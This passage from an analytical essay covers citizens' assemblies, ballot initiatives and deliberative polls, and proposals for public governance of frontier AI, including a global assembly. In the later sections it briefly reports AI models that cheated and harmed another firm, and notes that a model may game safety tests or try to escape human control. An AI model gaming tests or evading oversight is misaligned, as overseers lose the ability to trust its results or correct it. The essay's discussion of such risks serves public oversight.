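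Within days, Macron rejected three proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a 4 percent levy on large dividends, and accepted the other 146. Ministers then consulted the affected industries and wrote their own bill, which parliament amended. The climate law took effect in August 2021. The proposed referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

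The French government counted about 100 of the 146 accepted proposals as wholly or partly carried out. The environmental news site Reporterre examined the bill and other measures in March 2021 and found that the government had adopted about 10 percent of the proposals unchanged, altered 37 percent and dropped the rest.

The proposal on short flights explains much of the gap. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a low-carbon alternative took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours and stopped only three routes. The government could count the proposal as carried out, and Reporterre could count it as altered. Both methods give a proposal that would save a lot of carbon the same weight as one about labelling, so they give little idea of whether the law would meet the 40 percent target.

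The members rated the government's response in February 2021, before parliament had voted. On average they gave it 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their proposals, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France close to the target. They still gave citizens' conventions well over 7 as a way to improve democracy.

Macron's defence was that a text was not "the Bible or the Koran" just because 150 citizens had written it. He was right on constitutional principle, since a president can't hand parliament's powers to people nobody elected, but that was equally true when he made the promise in April 2019. He could have made and kept a more modest promise to introduce the members' text unchanged and let parliament amend it in public. Ministers did much of their filtering before the bill reached parliament, when it was hard for outsiders to see who had asked for which cut. Anyone who commissions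 an assembly on AI would face the same pressure to filter its proposals, because companies have strong interests in the details and easy access to the ministries that draft them.

### Shortcuts for poorly informed voters

A binding popular vote bypasses the ministries, but its result depends on what voters know. Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) is the best-known defence of voters who know little. It studies the November 1988 election, when Californians voted on five competing insurance reform initiatives, all long and technical. The insurance industry, trial lawyers and a consumer group allied with the campaigner Ralph Nader backed different measures, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million.

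Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. He asked how they had voted, tested their knowledge of the measures, and asked whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Voters who knew little about the measures voted much like the best-informed voters if they knew the industry's position, and differently if they did not. Only the Nader-backed measure, Proposition 103, passed, with 51 percent of the vote.

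The finding is encouraging, because a voter can learn one fact about an endorser far more easily than five technical texts. But an exit poll, like the Swiss surveys taken after federal votes, can't establish whether people used a cue to decide or picked it up along the way. People who know what the insurers want may also follow politics more closely.

The shortcut also works only if voters can tell what an endorser wants. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that listeners can learn from a speaker who they believe knows the subject and shares their interests, or from one who would be penalized for lying. Drivers who resented their premiums knew that insurers didn't share their interests, and could vote against the insurers' position.

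On Proposition 22, voters could easily tell what Uber wanted. Cues about AI are much less clear. Anthropic supported California's frontier AI law while trade associations opposed it, and OpenAI, which had fought the vetoed version, later asked for tougher rules. A voter who distrusts AI companies can't simply vote against them when they disagree with each other. On Proposition 24, privacy groups were on both sides. Party is often the simplest cue, but opinion on AI didn't follow party lines when Snohomish County chose AI as a subject.

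A company can also gain the support of a trusted endorser, as OpenAI did with Common Sense Media. If their merged chatbot initiative had reached the ballot, a parent who relied on Common Sense Media's endorsement would have voted yes without learning what the group had given up in the merger. Other child-safety groups would have campaigned against the measure, so the parent would have had to choose between endorsers with apparently similar aims, and could have learned why they disagreed only by reading the measure's text.

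### A page in Oregon's voters' guide

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gives voters a summary of an initiative's text, written by people with no stake in the initiative. The nonprofit Healthy Democracy designed the review, according to the Oregon Legislature's *What is the Citizens Initiative Review Commission?*. Legislators approved a trial in 2009 and made the review permanent in 2011.

Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* describes how a panel of 18 to 24 voters, chosen by lottery to represent the state, studies one initiative for three to five consecutive days, totaling at least 24 hours. Supporters and opponents get equal time unless a majority of the panel decides otherwise. The panel then writes statements of up to 250 words each, covering its key findings and the best case for and against the initiative. Campaigners who testified can comment on the arguments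 before the panel files them, and the secretary of state prints the statements in the voters' pamphlet.

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review Commission has better rules on who controls it than most assemblies do. Six of its 11 members are former panellists, chosen by other panellists, and two are former moderators. It can't take money from companies, unions or political action committees. But it chooses which measures to review, which matters when it can't afford to review them all.

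In 2010 a panel studied Measure 73, which imposed long minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021) reprints the panel's findings, including one, supported by 20 of the 24 members, that the measure would unintentionally expose 15- to 17-year-olds to 25-year minimum sentences. A voter who saw only a title about sex offenders would probably not have guessed this. Twenty-one members opposed the measure, but 57 percent of Oregon's voters approved it.

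In *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, John Gastil and colleagues (2018) tested how reading the panel's statement affected voters. In an online experiment, they randomly assigned about 400 Oregon voters to read the statement, other material or nothing. About two-thirds of those who didn't see the statement supported Measure 73, compared with about 40 percent of those who did. In a separate telephone survey, the link between reading the statement and voting no was less consistent.

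The researchers ran another online experiment in 2012, again with about 400 voters, on a measure about corporate tax refunds. Voters who read the panel's statement did better than a control group on nine of ten questions about the measure. They also learned more than people who read other parts of the voters' guide.

These effects are large, but they were measured in people who had just read the page as part of a survey. The knowledge questions also covered topics on the page, which gave its readers an advantage. In a real election, voters have to find the page in a thick pamphlet. Only about two in five Oregon voters had heard of the review by the end of the 2010 campaign, and about half had in later surveys.

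If 30 percent of voters read the page and it lowers their support for a measure by 27 points, as in the first experiment, statewide support falls by about eight points. That is enough to defeat a measure that would otherwise have received 57 percent of the vote, but not 65 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who choose to read such a page tend to know more already and so learn less from it.

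Even a small effect can decide a close vote. In 2014 a panel reviewed Measure 92, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. Of the measures reviewed so far, it is the closest to AI regulation, where the science is also disputed and industry also spends heavily. The panellists opposed it 11 to 9, and voters rejected it by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million.

The review still exists in law, but the commission has not convened a panel on a state measure since 2018, largely for lack of money. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished the review, but the state's official statutes still provide for it (the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250*). There was nothing to review in 2026 because no citizen initiative qualified for Oregon's general election, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 will be the first even-numbered year since 1966 without an initiative* (2026).

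Healthy Democracy and its partners tried the design in several other states, including California, and the Swiss city of Sion used a similar panel before a federal vote on affordable housing in 2020. But none of these places has made it a regular part of its elections. The ban on company and union money protects a panel's independence but also rules out the most obvious donors. A small charge on campaigns that spend more than, say, $5 million would pay for several panels a year without letting any donor choose which measures the panels review.

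### A panel with two rival AI measures

If Common Sense Media and OpenAI hadn't merged their chatbot initiatives, Californians might have voted on both in November 2026. Under California's conflict rule, a yes vote for one could then have helped to cancel the other.

| Voters | Strict measure | Weak measure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 prefer the strict one but would accept the weak one | Yes | Yes |
| 12 want only the strict one | Yes | No |
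| 18 want only the weak one | No | Yes |
| 30 want neither | No | No |
| Total yes votes | 52 | 58 |

Both measures pass and the weak one prevails, even though 52 people prefer the strict measure and only 18 prefer the weak one. If ten of the first 40 had voted no on the weak measure, it would have failed with 48 votes and the strict one would have become law. But that tactic is risky, because if four other supporters of the strict measure had changed their minds, that measure would have failed too and the state would have got neither.

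A panel under Oregon's rules would have explained only part of this. Each measure reviewed must have its own panel, according to Public.Law's *ORS 250.139*. The panel on the strict text would presumably have heard Common Sense Media in favour and OpenAI against, and the panel on the weak text would have heard the reverse. Each could have put the conflict clause among its key findings, and the panel on OpenAI's text could also have pointed out how little that text added to existing law. Neither panel would have been asked to compare the two texts, which is what most voters would have wanted.

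The commission could also have reviewed just one of the measures, since the statute requires it to consider whether it has enough money. That could have been worse than reviewing neither. If a panel had published the strict measure's weaknesses but not its rival's, some readers might have chosen the rival for that reason alone.

One panel reviewing both measures over a longer period would work better. It could write a key finding on each, a short comparison and a plain explanation of how votes for one affect the other. Oregon would need to change its statute to allow this, and the panel would need witnesses who don't represent either sponsor. The advocates who later criticised the merged chatbot measure would have been good candidates. Panellists could probably judge whether a definition of harm covers a depressed 13-year-old. They would have more trouble deciding whether age estimation is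 reliable enough, and their most useful finding on that question might be that the experts disagreed.

A joint panel would still need both rival measures to reach the ballot, and the sponsors of these two combined them after only five weeks. Oregon's panels meet after a measure has qualified, when nobody can change the text. In California, a panel could meet during the 30-day comment period, while sponsors can still amend their draft. It couldn't review every filing, because most never attract a serious campaign, but a sponsor confident in its text might ask for a review and print the findings on its petitions. The sponsors could still negotiate a merger afterwards, but the panel would already have published the weaknesses in their texts.

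## Assemblies for frontier AI: company forums and the proposed global assembly

AI companies began consulting the public in 2022, and some of their forums were far larger than the assemblies in Belgium, Switzerland and Snohomish County. The companies chose the questions and made no promise to follow the answers. In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of frontier AI.

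### What the companies asked

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Participants' role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Over 6,000 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | Rate proposals drafted for them |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | Rate proposals drafted for them |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | Write rules and vote on other people's |
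| OpenAI, 2023 to 2024 | Ten research teams, which found their own participants | Ways for the public to set rules for AI | Varied by team |

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran both these Meta forums as deliberative polls. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss proposals in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again, so researchers can measure how far opinions moved. After the 2023 forum, a larger share of participants thought AI had a positive effect, though Americans remained the least convinced. Majorities accepted chatbots that sound human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. The lab ran another forum for Meta in 2024, on AI agents, with people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

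Meta published the results and said it would learn from them, but it is hard to trace any particular rule in its products to a vote. Meta set other rules without consulting a forum. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that had run Meta's forums, wrote soon afterwards that the same small group of people often decides such rules behind closed doors (Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*).

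Anthropic went further in 2023 and trained a model using public input. With the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's. They used Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote and doesn't let them reply to one another. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with support across the groups, and turned them into a "constitution", a list of principles used to train the model.

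About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public version did as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the staff's version, and showed less bias across nine social categories. But the method keeps only principles that most people can accept. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty, so the organisers left that question out, and Anthropic had to settle it some other way in training.

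When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. This gave the thousand participants some influence, but the company chose which principle to adopt.

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams testing ways for the public to decide what rules AI should follow. The total was about a tenth of what it reportedly planned to spend on its Californian chatbot initiative. The call for proposals said the results would not be binding, according to Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba also asked Tang how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy, and where such systems fail, according to a transcript from moda, Taiwan's digital ministry.

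The grants led OpenAI to set up a small team on public input. In 2025 the company surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants. It found broad agreement, changed some passages where people disagreed, and rejected or put off other changes.

### Independence when the company sets the question

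Sponsors can give up a good deal of control. Meta let university researchers run its forums and publish the results, and OpenAI let its grantees choose their own methods. These arrangements help prevent biased briefings and suppressed findings.

In these exercises the company chose the questions, and it never asked participants whether it should build a more capable model, how quickly, or who should be able to stop it. A person invited to rate whether a chatbot may remember conversations has no way to say that the company should first prove it can control the model. Panels in Belgium and Snohomish County also got questions that took AI for granted, but the authorities asking them weren't selling the product.

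In 2025 Stanford announced a forum on AI agents with several sponsors, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Sharing the cost stops one firm from steering the forum towards its own product, but all the sponsors have an interest in people using agents. If companies above a certain size instead paid a levy to a body that picks the questions, the funders would not control the agenda. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, asks companies to act on their stated commitment to democratic governance. An easy way to start would be to promise to answer each recommendation in public by a fixed date.

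Landemore has argued that the companies may nevertheless be the best placed to consult the world. In a passage quoted in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, she wrote that OpenAI passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, that Meta's assistant has as many, and that no government or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. She was an adviser to OpenAI's grant programme, according to a disclosure in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), which she wrote with Andrew Sorota and Tang.

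However, a consultation through the companies' apps wouldn't be representative, even if it reached many people. App users are self-selected, and OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their assistants in China. The consultation would therefore miss about a sixth of humanity and the country whose intentions matter most to an agreement on the pace of AI development.

### The stag hunt

By the time Landemore and Tang published their proposal on 23 September 2026, the leaders of the main American laboratories were saying that AI development might be too fast. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace and promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company's systems, similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to back an international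 slowdown.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that frontier AI companies can't simply agree to slow down. American companies fear each other, and so do Washington and Beijing. The two races are linked because American companies and officials use the Chinese threat as their main argument against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang think the race to develop frontier AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as many people describe it, in which racing is each player's best choice whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Here the stag is a frontier that advances slowly enough for developers to make it safe, and the hare is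 the lead that a single laboratory or country gets by racing ahead.

Invented numbers make the difference clear. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by slowing down if it is sure B will slow down (4 against 3), and by racing if it is sure B will race (2 against 0). Mutual slowing and mutual racing are both stable, so A's choice depends on what it believes B will do.

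Suppose A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so slowing down is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Making each side more confident that the other will slow down could therefore end the race without punishing anyone.

More players make this harder. If A has five rivals that decide independently, and each is 90 percent likely to keep its word, the chance that all five do so is only about 59 percent. A should therefore race, even though each rival is quite trustworthy.

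The argument depends on racing alone being worth 3, as in the table. If it were worth 5, A would do better by racing at any value of *p*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Only penalties could then change the result, however much the players trusted each other. Landemore and Tang use the lower number because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader.

People who doubt that danger will put the number higher. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). There is some evidence on the other side, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*), and neither waited for a treaty. However, they did so after embarrassing incidents, and temporarily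 slowing one kind of training is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

Landemore and Tang may therefore be right about the laboratories but wrong about the governments. A witness could then calm the race within the United States but do little about the one between the US and Chinese governments.

### Verification and a credible witness

Landemore and Tang say that assurance needs verification, meaning a way to check whether each player is keeping to the pace, and a witness all the players believe. They think verification is already taking shape through the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is a good argument for letting outsiders in. OpenAI admitted in its report on the breach that its models had cheated before, but as Tang (2026) points out in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, this became public only after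 they had harmed another firm.

But the laboratories bring in these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes the evaluators as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that make them. If an evaluator reports that OpenAI has stayed within OpenAI's limits, Anthropic learns little about how fast OpenAI is moving. The Chinese government learns even less, because it has no reason to trust an American firm that an American company brought in.

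A lottery prevents anyone from choosing members for their loyalty. Members also have no career in the industry to protect, and they serve only temporarily. Landemore and Tang want the global assembly to reflect the diversity of humanity as a whole, so that no country could dismiss it as a tool of another.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check, and a model may score well on a safety test because its training taught it to game the test. An assembly therefore can't certify that a model is free of this risk, whichever experts testify.

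The pace of AI development could be easier to check than its safety, since inspectors can count chips and look for large training runs without settling how dangerous the resulting models are. But computing power is an unreliable guide to a model's ability, as California's threshold has shown. Inspectors would also need to see test results, which the laboratories hold.

A professional inspectorate might also reassure Beijing and Washington more than a lay assembly would as a witness. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses professional inspectors to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and rival powers accept much of what they report. The assembly would have a stronger claim to decide what inspectors should look for and how much risk is acceptable, because those are questions of value, on which experts have no special authority.

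### The Citizens' Track and the climate precedent

A separate campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, aims to put local assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. It mainly wants citizens to influence governments' talks at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign launched a white paper that month and followed it with recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

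Connected by Data, a British group, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the Belgian panel.

An earlier Connected by Data report, summarised by The Living Library, set out five designs:

- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly meets on AI;
- organisers around the world hold a series of linked dialogues;
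- a larger group takes part through technology;
- organisers of other deliberations add AI to their agendas.

The first is the least ambitious and probably the easiest to start, since governments already hold the summits and publish the reports. Landemore and Tang's proposal resembles the second. The Citizens' Track would give up some independence to be closer to decision-makers, and UN members could still ignore what it sent them.

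The only global assembly on this model so far was held in 2021, on the climate crisis. The organisers had a computer pick 100 points on the map, with more in densely populated areas. Local groups near each point recruited several candidates, and a final lottery chose 100 members, balanced by region, sex, age, education and attitude to climate change. The quota for attitude was a good safeguard. The Swiss assembly on AI collected similar information but did not use it.

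The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, with interpreters, and presented their work at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. This showed that organisers can recruit an ordinary cross-section of the world's people and get them to agree on a text. But the assembly had no formal standing at the conference, and no government had to respond to it. Its question, how to address the crisis fairly and effectively, was also so broad that few governments had reason to feel threatened.

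### Secret information

An assembly on the pace of frontier AI would need information that companies and governments guard closely, such as the results of tests on unreleased models. Some of it would be dangerous to share, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would reveal part of the method. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hazardous information and technical diagnosis among the limits on what an assembly can do.

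Members could work from summaries, but then they would depend on whoever wrote them. It would be better for the assembly to hire its own evaluators and have two teams examine the same system separately. If the teams disagreed, members would at least know that the question was open.

Tang would make the information public wherever possible. In a Japanese television interview, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said every check from now on must be open and transparent, so that outsiders can verify what AI is doing. Openness works for a laboratory's safety record and its compliance with a pledge, but much less well for a method of attacking power grids.

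### China

A panel of 100 with seats allocated by population would have about 17 members from China, 18 from India and 4 from the United States. American officials could reasonably object if that panel recommended a slowdown. If the organisers gave Americans more seats because most of the AI companies are in the United States, Chinese officials could reasonably object as well.

The Chinese government could also prevent local groups from recruiting, or influence who accepts. Even if it did neither, foreign observers would wonder whether Chinese members could vote for something their government opposed. Secret ballots would help, as they did in Snohomish County, but wouldn't remove the suspicion, which would keep the assembly from being a credible witness even if its members faced no actual pressure.

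Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, found the US and China further apart after this year's meetings. In July, China and 28 other countries created their own intergovernmental body on AI in Shanghai, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*.

Landemore and Tang's answer is that the players in a stag hunt don't need to like each other or accept a common ruler. Each needs only to believe that the others are keeping to the agreement, which is less than a world regulator would require. But the Chinese government would still have to let somebody inspect its laboratories, and an assembly has nothing to offer in return.

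### Enforcement and mandate

The assembly could not fine a company or switch off a data centre. In a true stag hunt it would not need those powers, because a player who trusts the others to cooperate has no reason to defect. Its power would be to report publicly that a laboratory had broken its word. Accurate reports could help sustain a slowdown, but they would also give rivals an excuse to break their own word, which could end it.

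Tang's favourite precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a binding treaty that also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Tang compares voluntary AI pledges with the early response to the ozone hole, when companies acted only after the protocol set an end date for the chemicals responsible. If AI needs shared rules of that kind, as Tang argues, governments would have to write them, and the assembly would be one adviser among many. Until then, Tang suggests that people use small models for everyday tasks and keep their freedom to switch, which is sensible but unlikely to affect how fast anyone trains a frontier model.

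Nobody has given the proposed global assembly a mandate. Ireland's parliament commissioned its assemblies and President Macron commissioned the French one, but no world parliament exists to commission a global one. Its authority would have to come from the fairness of the lottery that selects its members and the quality of its reasoning.

Supporters can point to five national polls from 2026, reported by Hendrix, in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could tell officials how much to slow AI, which systems to slow, and who should check, which a poll can't. The polls cover only Americans, though, and people in countries with fewer doctors and teachers may want AI sooner.

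The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han doubt the whole approach. In *AI and Democratic Publics* they object that advocates of lottery-chosen panels treat democracy mainly as a way to combine what people know. Citizens also get their way by organising, quarrelling and building groups that outlast any one meeting. The votes against data centres fit this description. Volunteers in Grove City got an enforceable rule because they could collect signatures and threaten the council with a vote, whereas members of a global assembly would go home to at least 49 countries with no organisation behind them.

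Landemore and her colleagues have long answered that such participation has deep roots, from Swiss open-air assemblies to Indian village councils. This is true, but those meetings are held by communities that already govern themselves.

### Speed

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If that rate held, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over *m* months. The table applies this formula to earlier assemblies.

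| Assembly | Period | Months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global climate assembly | First to last meeting | 2.5 | 1.6 times |
| Ireland, abortion | First to last weekend | 5 | 2.6 times |
| France, climate | First to last session | 8.5 | 5 times |
| Snohomish County, AI | Council's approval to last weekend | 11 | 8 times |
| Ireland, abortion | First weekend to referendum | 18 | 32 times |

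METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If growth continued at the same pace, that would reach 864 hours, or more than 21 working weeks, in the 18 months Ireland took to go from its first meeting to a vote. Members who had studied models that can do a few days' work would be advising on models that can finish a project of several months. Growth may slow, and METR's tasks are mostly software, so the figures are more an illustration of the problem's size than a forecast.

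Landemore accepts much of this. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), she wrote that an in-person global assembly would be right if there were a few years to spare, but that there may not be time. Her faster alternative is the mass consultation through AI companies' own models.

Taiwan is the best evidence that deliberation can be quick. In March 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, seeking advice on fake advertisements that used AI to impersonate celebrities. It then used a lottery to choose 447 of the thousands who volunteered, matching the group to the population, according to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's official site. They met in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Legislators passed a law that July, and Tang says impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year (SayIt).

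The whole process took about four months, or a little over one doubling. But Taiwan had a narrow question, a legislature ready to act and a single government that wanted an answer, and almost nobody except the swindlers opposed the result. A global assembly would have none of these advantages, and the need for interpreters would be enough to slow it down. Software can speed up the summarising, though Weinberg (2026) warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. An assembly judging AI companies would also need to be sure that those companies' models weren't writing its conclusions.

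A better reply is to ask the assembly for conditions that would still apply as models improve. A limit on the number of training operations might be useless within a year, but a condition such as "no company may let a model design its successor unless outsiders can inspect the work and stop it" would apply even to a model eight times as capable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* makes a similar proposal for emergencies, in which citizens set limits on official action in advance so that officials can respond quickly within them. Tang's comparison of AI tools to vehicles, from bicycles to rockets, also suggests different rules for different types of AI. Translation tools could keep accelerating while computing power moved away from systems that nobody understands.

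DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues the opposite, that deliberation may be useful because it slows decisions down a little. That holds only if the companies wait for the assembly's answer. Amodei and Altman could test their commitment to a slower pace by agreeing not to exceed a stated limit until an assembly had reported, with a deadline of, say, six months. Without such a promise, the fastest way to consult people worldwide is through the companies' own apps, so the companies being regulated would again host the consultation.
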